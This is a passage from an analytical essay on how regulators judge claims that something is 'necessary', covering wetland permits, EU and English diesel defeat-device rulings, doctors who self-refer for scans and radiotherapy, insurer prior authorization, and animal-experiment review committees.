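The reply is weaker when it is about the site or layout. When a Corps official refuses to let a developer fill a marsh, the developer can still build whatever it likes on dry land, so the official has not designed anything. Applicants can also keep a narrow purpose if they justify it. In the Environmental Law Reporter's *Northwest Envtl. Defense Ctr. v. Wood* (1996), a court let an electronics company fill 10.4 acres of wetland in Oregon for a semiconductor plant, because the record contained substantial evidence of legitimate economic reasons for the company's choices.

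Cost needs similar treatment. Under the guidelines, an unreasonably expensive alternative is not practicable, but one that costs "somewhat more" may be. Wetland is often cheaper than comparable dry land, so if any saving counted as part of the purpose, the rule would encourage developers to build on wetland.

### Choosing how general a purpose should be

In the Toledo case, Thomas asked how to tell general goals from specific ones, and who should do it. There is no formula for this, but regulators can make the choice less arbitrary.

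Officials can define the purposes of common types of project before anyone applies, so that they don't have to argue the point with each developer. In 1976, for example, the Army Corps of Engineers decided that the basic purpose of housing is shelter, even if the buyers also hope to go boating.

Kirsch and Rippy would separate the need from the purpose and state the need first. If a region is short of electricity, the need is to end that shortage, and the alternatives are all the reasonable ways to do so. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor could not shorten the list of alternatives by adding the growth of the nuclear industry to the need.

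A reviewer can also cross out each limiting word in the purpose and ask whether the project would still work. On Grand Isle the words were "contiguous", "fully integrated" and "waterfront". The applicant may keep a word if it has evidence, beyond its own preference, that the project would fail without that word. This test also helps when an application groups several products together, as can happen with the broad "uses" in EU chemical authorisations. One product with no substitute can then get others authorised that do have substitutes. If only one option is left, the reviewer should have to explain why in writing.

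Finally, the regulator should settle the purpose before the applicant buys the land or signs contracts that depend on the project. Marion had agreed to sell the rural district water from the new reservoir if it was allowed to build the dam. The Seventh Circuit held that private agreements cannot limit the public's interest in the environment, but by then the city had spent eight years on its plan for a single lake.

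## Carmakers and the engine-protection exception for diesel emissions

American developers could define a project's purpose so narrowly that only one marsh would serve it. European carmakers had less room to do this because lawmakers had listed the accepted purposes in the ban on software that weakens emission controls. Carmakers instead argued about how serious a danger to the engine must be to qualify for the exception, what counts as an alternative, and whether an alternative's cost matters. EU and English judges have since given opposite answers to several of these questions.

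### Exhaust recirculation and the temperature window

In the English High Court judgment *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others* (2026), Lady Justice Cockerill explained that diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx) when nitrogen and oxygen react at high pressure and temperature. These gases are dangerous to human health, particularly in towns, and help to form ozone and particle pollution.

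One remedy is exhaust gas recirculation (EGR). A valve sends some of the exhaust, which has little oxygen left, back into the cylinders. The fuel then burns at a lower temperature and with less oxygen, so less NOx forms.

The drawback is that the engine uses more fuel and makes more soot. Soot and a sticky varnish can build up in the valve and pipes, and a valve that sticks open can eventually make the engine hesitate or stall. Soot also fills the particulate filter faster, so the car has to burn the filter clean more often, which takes extra fuel and makes the engine noisier.

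A carmaker therefore has engineering reasons to recirculate less exhaust. It also has commercial reasons, because drivers like quiet, economical cars. Either kind of reason can lead to the same software setting, so no one can tell from the setting alone why the carmaker chose it.

A temperature window is the range of temperatures in which the software runs EGR at its full rate. In the Volkswagen Caddy van at issue in *GSMB Invest*, the window was 15 to 33 °C, and the van also had to be below 1,000 metres. Outside those conditions, the software gradually reduced EGR to zero, and NOx emissions rose above the legal limits. Volkswagen installed this window in a software update in May 2017, after its 2015 test-cheating scandal.

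The window easily covered the official test. Authorities at the time used the New European Driving Cycle, a laboratory run on rollers lasting about 20 minutes at 20 to 30 °C. The Euro 5 standard allowed a diesel car to emit an average of 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre over that run, and its successor, Euro 6, allowed 80.

### Who judged the need

Regulation 715/2007, the EU law on car emissions, bans defeat devices, which it defines as design elements that sense conditions such as temperature or speed in order to adjust the emission controls, and that make those controls less effective in normal use. The law exempts devices needed only to start the engine and devices that operate under conditions substantially included in the official tests. Carmakers defended temperature windows mainly under another exception, for protecting the engine "against damage or accident and for safe operation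 of the vehicle".

A carmaker needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a new type of car, so there was nominally a prior review. The carmaker had to tell the authority how its exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) system operated, including at low temperatures, and describe any effects on emissions. But the provision requiring this did not make the carmaker compare its design with alternatives.

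The same provision was stricter about equipment that removes NOx from the exhaust after it leaves the engine. The authority had to refuse approval unless the carmaker showed that this equipment would warm up within 400 seconds of a cold start at −7 °C. The provision did not require refusal if the carmaker's account of EGR was poor, and it exempted diesels from the low-temperature emissions test. The authority could therefore approve a diesel based on a written account of its emissions in the cold, without measuring them.

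The dealer who sold the Caddy said that Germany's Federal Office for Motor Vehicles had approved the temperature windows and that every maker of Euro 5 diesels used one. He added that the office had reviewed Volkswagen's update and found that it did not harm the durability of the pollution controls. That finding doesn't show that the window was necessary, since a device can leave the pollution controls in good condition without being needed to protect the engine.

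The German government defended the windows in court, and its arguments probably reflect the office's thinking. It said that deposits could block the EGR valve without warning, even in a well-maintained car, and that a sudden loss of power while overtaking could cause a serious accident. It also argued that the authority should judge "need" by the state of the art when it approved the car, not by the best available technology, and should balance the environment against carmakers' economic interests.

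The safety argument deserves an answer, because a car that loses power while overtaking also endangers people outside it. The argument about the state of the art is weaker, because it makes the existence of an alternative depend on what carmakers already do. If every carmaker uses a temperature window, that window is the state of the art, and carmakers would have little reason to develop an alternative.

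The German office did not accept everything that carmakers did. It later found that a device controlling the engine coolant temperature in some Mercedes cars was illegal.

Since 2016, EU rules have required carmakers to document and justify their auxiliary emission strategies, which are settings that depart from a car's usual emission controls in particular conditions. The authority can then examine a written claim of necessity before it approves the car. In April 2016 the EU also began to phase in a road test with portable measuring equipment, which carmakers have had to perform for new approvals since September 2017. A road test is much more likely than a laboratory test to detect a car that cleans its exhaust fully only in a warm laboratory.

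### The EU ruling of 2022

GSMB Invest, the company that owned the Caddy, sued the dealer in Austria to undo the sale. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the window was a defeat device and, if so, whether the exception could cover it.

The EU Court held that the window was a defeat device because normal use means real driving in the European Union, where temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres are ordinary. The dealer had objected that the software measured the air entering the engine, which is about 5 °C warmer than the air outside. By his account, the van cleaned its exhaust fully down to 10 °C outside, just below Germany's average annual temperature of 10.4 °C. Even if he was right, the van would have recirculated less exhaust whenever it was colder than 10 °C outside, which is much of the year in Germany.

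The Court then read the exception strictly, because it was an exception to a ban:

- The EGR valve, its cooler and the particulate filter are not part of the engine. Protecting them is not enough unless their failure would put the engine itself at risk.
- The danger must be immediate and serious enough to create a specific hazard while someone is driving. Clogging and ageing do not count, because they are foreseeable results of normal use.
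- The device must be needed both to protect the engine and to keep the car safe to drive.
- The need exists only if no other technical solution could avoid the danger when the authority approved the car.
- High research costs, expensive parts or more frequent maintenance cannot justify a device on their own.

The Court answered the German argument about carmakers' interests by pointing out that lawmakers had already considered costs when they set the emission limits. Carmakers could choose any technology to meet those limits. If cost also counted towards the exception, carmakers could cite it twice, first to get a looser limit and then to avoid meeting that limit.

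Finally, the Court ruled out any device that would operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions, even if it protected the engine and kept the car safe, because otherwise the exception could apply more often than the ban.

Unlike the other rules, this last one does not depend on necessity. A device could be the only way to prevent a fire and still fail it, in which case the carmaker would have to redesign the car. The rule is easier to apply, though, because an official needs little more than the temperature settings and weather records to judge how often a window would reduce recirculation. Judging whether the engine could survive more recirculation in the cold requires an understanding of the engine.

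The Court left the facts to the Austrian judges, so it did not decide whether the Caddy's engine needed the window. The Austrian court had already said that temperatures in Germany and Austria were below 15 °C more often than not, which would leave the dealer with little to argue.

### The English judgment of 2026

In the much larger English case, about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars sued many manufacturers. The High Court tried the legal issues on 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The claimants alleged about 40 defeat devices.

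On 10 July 2026 Cockerill rejected most of the allegations, mainly because she defined a defeat device more narrowly than the EU Court had. In her reading, the device must sense some feature of the official test and be meant to make the emission controls work better in the test than on the road. A temperature window that responds to cold weather does not meet that definition merely because the test takes place in a warm room. Most of the carmakers therefore did not need the exception.

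Only two devices met her definition. One was among the ten alleged against Mercedes and the other among the six alleged against Peugeot-Citroën, according to Brick Court Chambers (2026), some of whose members acted for Mercedes. The two devices affected three of the 20 sample vehicles.

Mr Justice Constable described both devices in a later ruling, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others* (2026). The Mercedes device controlled coolant temperature, and in test conditions a timer let it run for slightly longer than the test lasts. Mercedes's expert had no credible explanation for it, and Mercedes later removed it. The Peugeot-Citroën device split each main injection of fuel in two, primarily to reduce noise and soot. The conditions for it to run matched the fastest part of the test, but in a road test it ran for only one second.

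Because an appeal was almost certain, Cockerill also decided what the exception would mean if her definition was wrong. The EU Court's December 2020 ruling, made just before the transition period ended, still bound her. But Brexit left her free to depart from the court's later ruling in *GSMB Invest*, and she did so on four points.

| Question | EU Court, 2022 | English High Court, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
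| Is the EGR system part of the engine? | No | Yes |
| Must a device protect the engine and also keep the car safe? | Yes, both | No, either is enough |
| Does gradual clogging or ageing count as damage? | No | No |
| Can there be a need if another technical solution existed? | No | Sometimes, after weighing the risk against the cost of the alternative |
| Can a needed device operate for most of the year? | No | Yes |

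Her reason for separating safety from engine protection is persuasive. On the EU reading, a device that prevented a grave danger to other drivers would be illegal if it did not also protect the engine. Lawmakers also added the words about safe operation to an earlier draft that had covered only engine protection. But the word "and" joins the two conditions, and she conceded that the claimants' reading had considerable immediate attractions.

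She also thought it wrong to forbid a device because it runs for most of the year. She argued that if a setting is necessary for safety, it should not matter whether the danger is common or rare. Her logic is right, and the text does not limit how much of the year a device may run. But her approach removes the only condition that an official could check without relying on the carmaker's engineers.

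The two courts differ most on alternatives. Cockerill imagined a solution that worked perfectly but was encrusted with diamonds, and Ford imagined one that required a weekly visit to the garage. Under the EU ruling, a carmaker could not rely on such expense or inconvenience alone. Cockerill concluded that a device can be necessary if the alternatives would be unreasonable to adopt. Cost can be considered but will almost never be decisive.

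Like the EU Court, Cockerill relied on the recital that mentions carmakers' competitiveness and costs. She took it to mean that judges should consider cost when applying the exception, whereas the EU Court took it to mean that lawmakers had already done so. She also cited legislative papers which suggest that the Euro 5 limit was meant to be achievable without equipment for treating NOx in the exhaust. Such equipment existed but was still a niche product for cars, and a strict reading of "need" might indirectly require carmakers to fit it.

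Her version treats cost in a similar way to the American wetland rule. It is a sensible standard if the reviewer can find out what the alternatives cost without relying on the carmaker's figures.

Cockerill rejected the idea that carmakers have a general margin of discretion, and held that the facts determine whether a device is needed. The carmaker has the burden of proving that the exception applies. But if it makes an initial case that a device is needed, the burden shifts to the claimants to prove that an alternative technology existed and was available.

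The claimants found this very difficult. They suggested selective catalytic reduction and a second, low-pressure EGR circuit. In the first, the car injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to turn NOx into nitrogen and water. The second recirculates cleaner, cooler gas. The Renault and Nissan sample cars already had this circuit under Euro 5, but Cockerill considered both technologies still emerging at that time. An alternative had to be "mainstream and properly available", and the claimants had not shown how to calibrate it for each car or how much NOx it would have saved.

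Mr Carder, one of the claimants' experts, told the court that he "didn't think it was my job to design a new Ford vehicle". He was surely right, but if objectors have to come close to redesigning a product to show that a risk was unnecessary, few will succeed. These claimants had far more money and expertise than most objectors, and the expert reports in the case ran to more than 10,000 pages.

The dispute over AdBlue also shows how hard it is to separate danger from convenience. The claimants said that Mercedes injected less of it on the road so that drivers would not have to refill the tank between services. The carmakers argued that too much AdBlue can release ammonia, which is toxic. Cockerill thought that frequent or severe ammonia leaks could well justify some limits, but the amounts were not examined closely enough at trial to settle the question. The claim against Mercedes failed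 anyway because the claimants had not proved that the software made the emission controls less effective.

Cockerill let cost count and disagreed with the EU Court on most of the exception, but she was still largely unpersuaded by the claims of necessity she examined. She found that where the claimants could prove a defeat device under a wider definition, the carmakers' justifications would mostly have failed on the evidence. She left open that some might need to be weighed again if a higher court changed the definition.

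The definition made a large difference to the result. By Constable's count, the wider definition would have covered three of six alleged devices at Peugeot-Citroën and four of eight each at Renault and Nissan, but still only one of ten at Mercedes. The claimants calculated that under it, 12 of the 20 sample vehicles would have had an illegal device, instead of three. The High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), states that the wider definition would cover devices from every lead manufacturer, although Constable listed none for Ford. This discrepancy may come from a single Ford device that would count only on the claimants' broadest case.

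### The appeal and the compensation trial

The claimants want to overturn the narrow definition. They argue that it conflicts with EU case law and allows devices in England and Wales that are illegal in the EU (Solicitors Journal, *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling*, 2026). On 8 October 2026, Cockerill refused them permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). They can still ask the Court of Appeal directly, and Leigh Day announced that they would (*Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026).

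A trial on compensation was due to begin on 26 October 2026. After losing most of their case, the claimants asked to postpone the trial until the appeal was over. Constable postponed it for the other manufacturers but kept the date for Mercedes, which wanted the claims against it resolved. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that the company told a London court its customers had suffered no losses.

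The claimants seek at least £500 each for distress, plus compensation for the lower value of their cars. About 450,000 of them are suing Mercedes, and they contend that at least half of its cars have the coolant device. If they were right about the device and each affected claimant received £500, distress payments alone would exceed £110 million. A sum that large might make a carmaker more careful about calling a device necessary. But it would go only to people who acquired the cars, although other people also breathed the exhaust.

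### How much pollution came from claims of necessity

A diesel car can emit more NOx on the road than in the test for several reasons, only one of which involves a claim of necessity.

Volkswagen's original software detected the official emissions test and switched to a dirtier mode afterwards. Engine protection could not justify using that mode on every journey except the test, so the pollution from that software resulted from fraud. Cockerill stressed that nobody in the English case had accused any carmaker of using the same device.

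Other differences come from the test itself. It averages emissions over 11 kilometres of fairly gentle driving, so a car that accelerates hard up a hill may exceed the limit even with its emission controls working as well as they can. Everyone in the English case agreed that these cars did not have to meet the test limits outside the test. The EU Court took a stricter view, saying that cars must comply at temperatures well below 15 °C.

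In the EU, the extra NOx from a temperature window is the part of the gap between test and road emissions whose legality depends on a claim that the engine needs the window. Under Cockerill's definition, the same window is usually legal whether or not the engine needs it, so in England the extra NOx is another lawful part of that gap.

Road measurements alone cannot separate these causes because the equipment records only how much NOx leaves the exhaust. To isolate the effect of one software setting, engineers would have to change only that setting and test the car again. The experts in the English case restored old versions of the software and tested the sample cars in the laboratory and on the road, but Cockerill still found no entirely satisfactory way to calculate the effect of a single setting. Any estimate of the deaths caused by diesel cars' excess NOx therefore overstates the harm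 from settings that carmakers claimed were necessary, unless it excludes the pollution due to Volkswagen's fraud and to the limits of the test.

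## Doctors who profit from the tests and treatments they judge necessary

Every carmaker in the diesel cases gained if its temperature window counted as necessary, so nobody could compare its judgment with that of a carmaker that had nothing to gain. That comparison is possible in medicine, because some doctors own a scanner and earn money from each scan they order, while others send patients to someone else's scanner and earn nothing. If the two groups see similar patients, the difference in how often they order scans is an estimate of how much the money influences them.

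### Who justifies a dose of radiation

Radiation safety rules usually limit exposure from regulated activities to 1 millisievert a year for a member of the public and an average of 20 a year for a worker. Patients have no limit, although a single abdominal CT scan can deliver close to 10. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, exempts patients because a fixed limit could keep someone from having a scan she needs. The patient also benefits from the exposure, unlike a person who lives beside a nuclear plant.

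Patients depend on what the profession calls justification, a judgment that an exposure to radiation will do more good than harm. Professional bodies and health authorities can judge whether a type of scan is generally useful for a type of illness. But a practitioner has to decide whether a particular patient needs it now, and European law requires her to consider techniques that would serve the same purpose with less or no radiation.

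British rules on medical radiation distinguish the referrer, who requests an exposure, from the practitioner, who decides whether it is justified. One person may do both jobs, and a dentist who X-rays his own patients usually does. A doctor with a scanner in the office may order the scan, perform it, interpret it and collect the fee.

### Doctors who own scanners

Self-referral means sending a patient for a test or treatment to a business in which the doctor or a close relative has a financial interest, including the doctor's own practice. Hillman and colleagues (1990) studied it using private insurance claims for 65,517 episodes of care by 6,419 doctors. The patients had acute respiratory symptoms, low back pain or difficulty urinating, or were pregnant. Doctors with imaging equipment in their offices obtained images at least four times as often as doctors who always sent patients to radiologists,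 and the result held when the researchers accounted for specialty.

Money may not explain all of this very large gap. A doctor who expects to order many X-rays has more reason to buy a machine, so part of the gap may have existed before the purchase. Hillman and colleagues also could not tell which group was ordering the right number.

Later comparisons mostly found smaller gaps. Ramsey Kilani and colleagues pooled five studies and found that self-referring doctors ordered 2.48 times as much imaging as other doctors on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging. They attributed 59.7% of the self-referring doctors' imaging to self-referral. That figure is the excess over other doctors as a share of the total (1.48 divided by 2.48), so it is correct only if the two groups would have ordered equally often without the financial interest.

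It is better to follow the same doctors as their incentives change. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, did this in *Higher Use of Advanced Imaging Services by Providers Who Self-Refer* (2012), using claims from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65. GAO identified doctors and other clinicians who began to self-refer in 2009. They ordered an average of 25.1 MRI scans in 2008 and 42.0 in 2010, an increase of 67%. Orders fell slightly among clinicians who had self-referred all along and among those who never did.

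But many clinicians who switched to self-referral had also joined a new practice, which might have had more patients or different habits. Among those who stayed in the same practice, MRI orders rose by 21.0% and CT orders by 14.4%. These figures are more useful, though they may still be too high. The auditors counted a clinician as self-referring after a single in-house scan, so clinicians whose patients happened to need more scans were more likely to be counted as having switched. An in-house scanner is also more convenient, which could increase orders even if the clinician didn't profit from them.

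The auditors estimated that self-referral added more than 400,000 MRI and CT referrals in 2010, at a cost of about $109 million. They assumed that self-referring clinicians would otherwise have ordered at the same rate as others of the same specialty and practice size. But in four of the 13 specialties with enough data on CT, including family practice and internal medicine, clinicians who did not self-refer generally ordered more scans than those who did.

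The association persists in newer data. HealthDay's *Odds of imaging order higher when clinicians self-interpret* describes a study of 24.2 million Medicare visits from 2021 to 2023. Patients were less likely to have imaging if their practice left all the interpretation to radiologists.

### Urologists who bought radiotherapy equipment

Prostate cancer is a clearer test of whether profit influences doctors' judgment, because doctors often consider several treatments equally appropriate for a tumor that has not spread. A surgeon can remove the prostate, or a specialist can implant radioactive seeds in it (brachytherapy). Intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT), which is among the most expensive options, aims shaped beams at the tumor from outside the body. Some men choose active surveillance, with regular tests and treatment only if the cancer progresses.

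Urologists usually make the diagnosis, and patients rely heavily on their advice. In a 2013 *New England Journal of Medicine* study, Jean Mitchell of Georgetown University examined what happened when urology groups acquired IMRT. According to the ASCO Post's *Urologist Ownership of Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy Services Significantly Increases Use of Treatment*, she matched 35 groups that acquired IMRT between 2005 and 2010 with 35 private groups that did not. She also compared 11 groups that acquired it with urologists employed at 11 leading cancer centers.

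In the 35 groups, the share of patients who had IMRT rose by 19.2 percentage points after the purchase. It rose by 1.3 points in the comparison groups, a difference of 17.9 points, or 16.4 after statistical adjustment. Compared with the cancer centers, the adjusted difference was 29.3 points.

GAO's *Higher Use of Costly Prostate Cancer Treatment by Providers Who Self-Refer* (2013) found a similar change by following individual clinicians instead of matched groups.

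| Study | What it measured | Began to self-refer: before and after | Did not self-refer: same periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, imaging | MRI scans ordered per clinician | 25.1 → 42.0 | 20.6 → 19.2 |
| GAO, prostate cancer | Patients referred for IMRT | 37.0% → 54.2% | 31.4% → 33.1% |
| Mitchell, 35 private groups | Patients treated with IMRT | 13.1% → 32.3% | 14.3% → 15.6% |
| Mitchell, 11 cancer centers | Patients treated with IMRT | 9.0% → 42.0% | 7.9% → 8.3% |

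A comparison group accounts for changes that affected all urologists, such as new treatment guidelines, but not for the possibility that the groups that bought IMRT had come to believe in it. According to MDedge, Mitchell's own alternative explanations included a belief that IMRT has fewer side effects and the need to recover an investment of roughly $2 million, though the second is also a financial interest. NEJM Journal Watch notes that Mitchell did not assess whether treatment was appropriate or adjust for patients' preferences.

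Figures in the auditors' report make money a more convincing explanation. Self-referring clinicians in practices made up mainly of urologists and cancer specialists referred about 52% of their patients for IMRT, compared with 36% in multispecialty practices. The latter figure was not far above the 33% among clinicians who did not self-refer. Patients in both kinds of practice probably had access to a radiation oncologist, so access alone does not explain the gap. Each urologist's share of the profit was probably smaller in the multispecialty practices, which were larger.

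In New York, where the auditors had clinical records, self-referring clinicians were 91% more likely than others to choose IMRT for low-risk cancer, but only 33% more likely for high-risk cancer. A financial interest can influence a decision most when the medical reasons for choosing one treatment over another are weakest.

In Mitchell's 35 groups, IMRT mostly replaced other treatments. Brachytherapy fell from 18.6% of patients to 5.6%, and hormone therapy from 16.5% to 8.4%, while active surveillance stayed at about 27%. Most of these men would have been treated anyway, so the owners mainly changed their judgment about which treatment to use. But in the 11 groups compared with cancer centers, surveillance fell from 33.9% to 27.6%, so some men there may have had treatment they would otherwise have avoided.

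### The case for self-referral

Doctors who self-refer say that having everything in one place spares patients a second trip and lets them start treatment at once, an argument set out in a conference abstract, *Does self-referral for imaging actually yield "same-day service"?* (2009). This is a good reason to have a scanner in the office if doctors use it to scan patients during the same visit.

Doctors who refer patients for scans on their own equipment mostly do not spare them a second trip, at least for advanced scans. According to AuntMinnie's *Health Affairs articles explode self-referral myths*, Medicare data from 2006 and 2007 showed that self-referral led to same-day imaging for only 15% of procedures such as CT and MRI. An advisory commission to Congress found that under a quarter of MRI and CT scans, and 8.4% of brain MRI scans, were done on the day of an office visit. The other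 patients had to make a separate trip and could have gone to an independent center. The argument that self-referral is convenient for patients is probably stronger for plain X-rays, which a doctor can take in minutes.

The evidence is mostly against the idea that self-referring doctors have sicker patients. In the imaging audit, their patients were slightly healthier than other doctors' patients. Harvard Gazette's *Economic motivation could underlie some ordering of imaging tests* (2007) reports that in a study led by Scott Gazelle, accounting for age and other illnesses made the gap in imaging larger. Patients' preferences are harder to rule out as an explanation, since a man who already wants radiation may look for a urologist who offers it.

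Self-referring doctors could also argue that they order the right number of scans and everyone else orders too few. The comparisons of ordering rates cannot refute this, but if it were true, the extra scans should improve patients' health.

Jacqueline Baras Shreibati and Laurence Baker looked for such an improvement in Medicare patients with low back pain, comparing care before and after their doctors appeared to acquire a financial interest in MRI. Radiology Business' *Self-Referring Physicians Order More MRI Scans* reports that scans rose by 13% among orthopedists' patients and 32% among primary care doctors' patients. Orthopedists' patients who had a scan were also more likely to have back surgery, but there was no definitive evidence that the scans or the surgery helped. Insurance claims don't record pain, so the researchers could have missed a benefit.

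*Imaging Self-Referral Associated With Higher Costs And Limited Impact On Duration* (Hughes, Bhargavan and Sunshine, 2010) similarly found higher costs and little effect on how long an illness lasted. Financial Advisor's *Prostate cancer radiation therapy rises when doctors own machine* reports a more worrying finding by Mitchell, that doctors who owned IMRT machines treated men aged 80 and over as aggressively as younger men. Early prostate cancer usually grows slowly, so some of these men may have had the side effects without living long enough to benefit.

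Many of the researchers' sponsors had a stake in the findings. Sunshine worked for the American College of Radiology, whose members lose business when other doctors buy scanners. The American Society for Radiation Oncology paid for Mitchell's study, and a urologists' association accused that society of trying to win back market share, according to OncLive's *At Issue IMRT Self-Referral*.

On the other side, the American Medical Association commissioned the actuarial firm Milliman to analyze Medicare claims from 2008 to 2012. ASNC's *Milliman study provides new evidence against in-office ancillary restrictions* presents the result as evidence that self-referral does not encourage inappropriate use or raise spending. Milliman sensibly included hospital outpatient claims, since a scan that moves from a hospital to a doctor's office is not an extra scan. But the GAO auditors had also counted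 switchers' scans wherever they took place, so a move out of hospitals cannot explain the increase they found. The GAO's evidence is the most trustworthy because its auditors had no financial stake in the scans.

### Taking away the profit

Congress tried to remove the incentive with the Stark law, passed in 1989 for laboratory tests and extended in 1993 to imaging, radiotherapy and other services. The law forbids doctors to refer Medicare patients for these services to businesses in which the doctors have a financial interest. The ban applies whether or not the service is necessary, so nobody has to judge the doctor's medical decision.

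The law exempts services that a practice provides in its own offices. This exception makes sense for a blood test that the doctor needs before the patient leaves, but it also covers MRI, CT and IMRT. GAO auditors found that from 2004 to 2010, the self-referred share of scans outside hospitals grew from 16.3% to 24.2% for MRI and from 26.8% to 37.0% for CT. Doctors without a scanner could lease blocks of time on someone else's and bill Medicare for the scans. Diagnostic Imaging's *Specialists garner bigger share of medical imaging* described this as legal under another exception. The president's budget for 2014 proposed excluding certain services from the in-office exception, but Congress did not adopt the proposal.

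Medicare has also tried to make scans less profitable. In 2007 it cut its fees for many scans done outside hospitals, and its spending on MRI there fell by 35% in a year. The number of self-referred MRI scans still rose from about 560,000 to 620,000. When the auditors proposed a further cut for self-referred scans, the Department of Health and Human Services objected that doctors might order even more to protect their incomes.

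Since 2010, self-referring doctors have had to tell patients in writing that they can have certain advanced scans elsewhere. The notice helps patients who want another provider, but it doesn't help them judge whether they need the scan.

### Asking another doctor

In a New York program in the 1970s, patients needed a second opinion before elective surgery, and the consultants did not confirm the need for 17.6% of the operations. In 1976 a congressional subcommittee applied this rate to the whole country and estimated that American surgeons performed 2.4 million unnecessary operations a year.

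The estimate was too high because it treated every disagreement as the first surgeon's mistake. The consultant might have been wrong, and some patients later had the operation for good reasons. But the disagreements are worth investigating, because a consultant who will not perform the operation has no fee at stake. Second opinions help less when the whole specialty shares a mistaken belief. If most urologists overrate a treatment, a second urologist will probably recommend it too.

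### A reviewer with the opposite bias

Prior authorization is a form of prior review in which a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a test or treatment. The party that pays therefore decides whether the care is necessary. An insurer that receives a fixed amount for each patient keeps what it does not spend on care, so it has a reason to deny necessary care, just as a doctor who owns a scanner has a reason to order unnecessary scans.

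Prior authorization reduces use. Zarek Brot-Goldberg and colleagues (2023) studied Medicare drug plans, to which the government assigns many low-income patients at random. Patients whose plan required authorization for a drug used it 26.8% less. About half of those who went without it took a related drug, and the other half took none. The plans saved about $96 per patient per year and created about $10 in paperwork costs. These figures leave out any effect on patients' health.

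Patients bear the delays and mistakes. More than nine in ten doctors in the American Medical Association's surveys say that prior authorization delays care, although doctors have their own reasons to dislike it. There is better evidence from 2022, when the health department's inspector general reported on a sample of requests that large insurers had denied in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. In that sample, 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them.

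If that error rate is typical, Medicare Advantage insurers, which deny around 6% of requests, wrongly deny a little under 1% of all requests. They receive about 50 million a year, so that is roughly 400,000 mistakes. Patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of denials in 2023, according to the health research organization KFF, and won more than 80% of those appeals. The appealed cases were probably stronger than average, so this doesn't mean that 80% of all denials were wrong.

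When an insurer can veto a doctor's orders, the stricter party sets the threshold, so their opposing biases don't cancel out. Suppose a scan is worth doing if its medical value is above 50 on a scale of 100. A doctor who profits from scans orders every one above 30, and an insurer approves only those above 60. The insurer stops the wasteful scans between 30 and 50, but also the useful ones between 50 and 60. An appeal to someone with no financial stake could restore the useful scans, if patients appeal.

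### Medicare's appropriate-use program

In 2014 Congress tried using a reviewer with no financial interest. Doctors ordering advanced scans for Medicare patients would have to consult software that compared each order with guidelines, mostly from medical societies. The software would rate the scan but could not block it. Medicare would later require prior authorization only from the doctors who strayed furthest from the guidelines, up to 5% of those who ordered scans.

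In an earlier trial, the software could not rate roughly two-thirds of orders because it found no relevant guideline. Among the orders it could rate, the share rated inappropriate fell from about 11% to 6%. Some of that improvement may have come from doctors learning which reasons for a scan got a good rating, since they supplied the reasons themselves.

Medicare postponed the program's penalties several times, then paused the whole program in 2024 and withdrew its regulations. The main obstacle was Congress's requirement that Medicare check, before paying for a scan, that the ordering doctor had consulted the software. Medicare concluded that its payment system could not do this check reliably and would reject valid claims. The bill usually came from whoever performed the scan, so a radiologist could lose the fee because another doctor had not consulted the software.

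## Review committees inside the institution: animal experiments and dangerous pathogens

In American research, a committee at the researcher's own institution usually asks whether the work is necessary, on behalf of the laboratory animals or the people an escaped virus might infect. These animals and people can't seek a second opinion the way a patient can before an operation, because the animals can't ask anyone and the people don't know there is anything to ask about.

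Committee members don't run the experiment they are judging, so they are more detached than a urologist who owns a radiotherapy machine. But they work for an institution that depends on research grants, and many will later need the same colleagues to approve their own proposals. Some AI companies have internal safety boards in a similar position.

### How an American animal experiment gets approved

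The Animal Welfare Act covers laboratory animals such as dogs, rabbits and monkeys. It does not cover birds or laboratory rats and mice, which are the animals used in most American experiments. (A separate federal policy extends committee review to all vertebrates in research that the Public Health Service funds.) Under the Act, an experiment goes through these steps:

1. The researcher writes a protocol, which describes the experiment and explains why it needs live animals. If a procedure could cause more than brief pain or distress, she must also document that she considered alternatives. She has to give an assurance that she isn't needlessly repeating earlier work.
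2. An Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee reviews the protocol and may demand changes. The institution appoints the members, who must include a veterinarian and one person from outside the institution.
3. The committee inspects the laboratories every six months and reviews continuing work at least once a year.
4. Veterinarians from the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), make unannounced inspections and read some of the protocols.

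Researchers must consider alternatives to animal experiments but don't have to use them, as the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine points out in *Audit Published in Research Integrity and Peer Review Identifies Key Failings* (2025). This rule is weaker than a full necessity test. The group campaigns for replacing animals in research, but its description of the rule is fair.

The committees may also skip asking whether the experiment would achieve its purpose. According to the review *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, the United States and Canada do not require them to assess scientific validity. An experiment too badly designed to answer its question can't be necessary for that purpose, even if the researcher has looked carefully for substitutes.

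### What the government's auditors found

The USDA Office of Inspector General's *APHIS Animal Care Program Inspection and Enforcement Activities* (2005) found that failures in the search for alternatives were the most common violation at research facilities. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2004, inspectors cited 322 facilities for these failures, about 29% of the total. The review committees should have noticed them before approving the protocols.

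In 2014 the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that the problems had continued. Over three years, inspectors had cited 531 of 1,117 facilities for 1,379 violations of the committee rules. Of these, 727 were monitoring failures, including inadequate veterinary care, and 566, at 288 facilities, concerned protocol review, including inadequate searches for alternatives. The two audits grouped violations differently, so they don't show whether the searches got better or worse.

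An inadequate search doesn't prove that an alternative existed, and some of the researchers probably knew their field well but filled in the form carelessly. However, the written search is often the only evidence that anyone looked, so an inspector can't easily tell whether the decision itself was careless.

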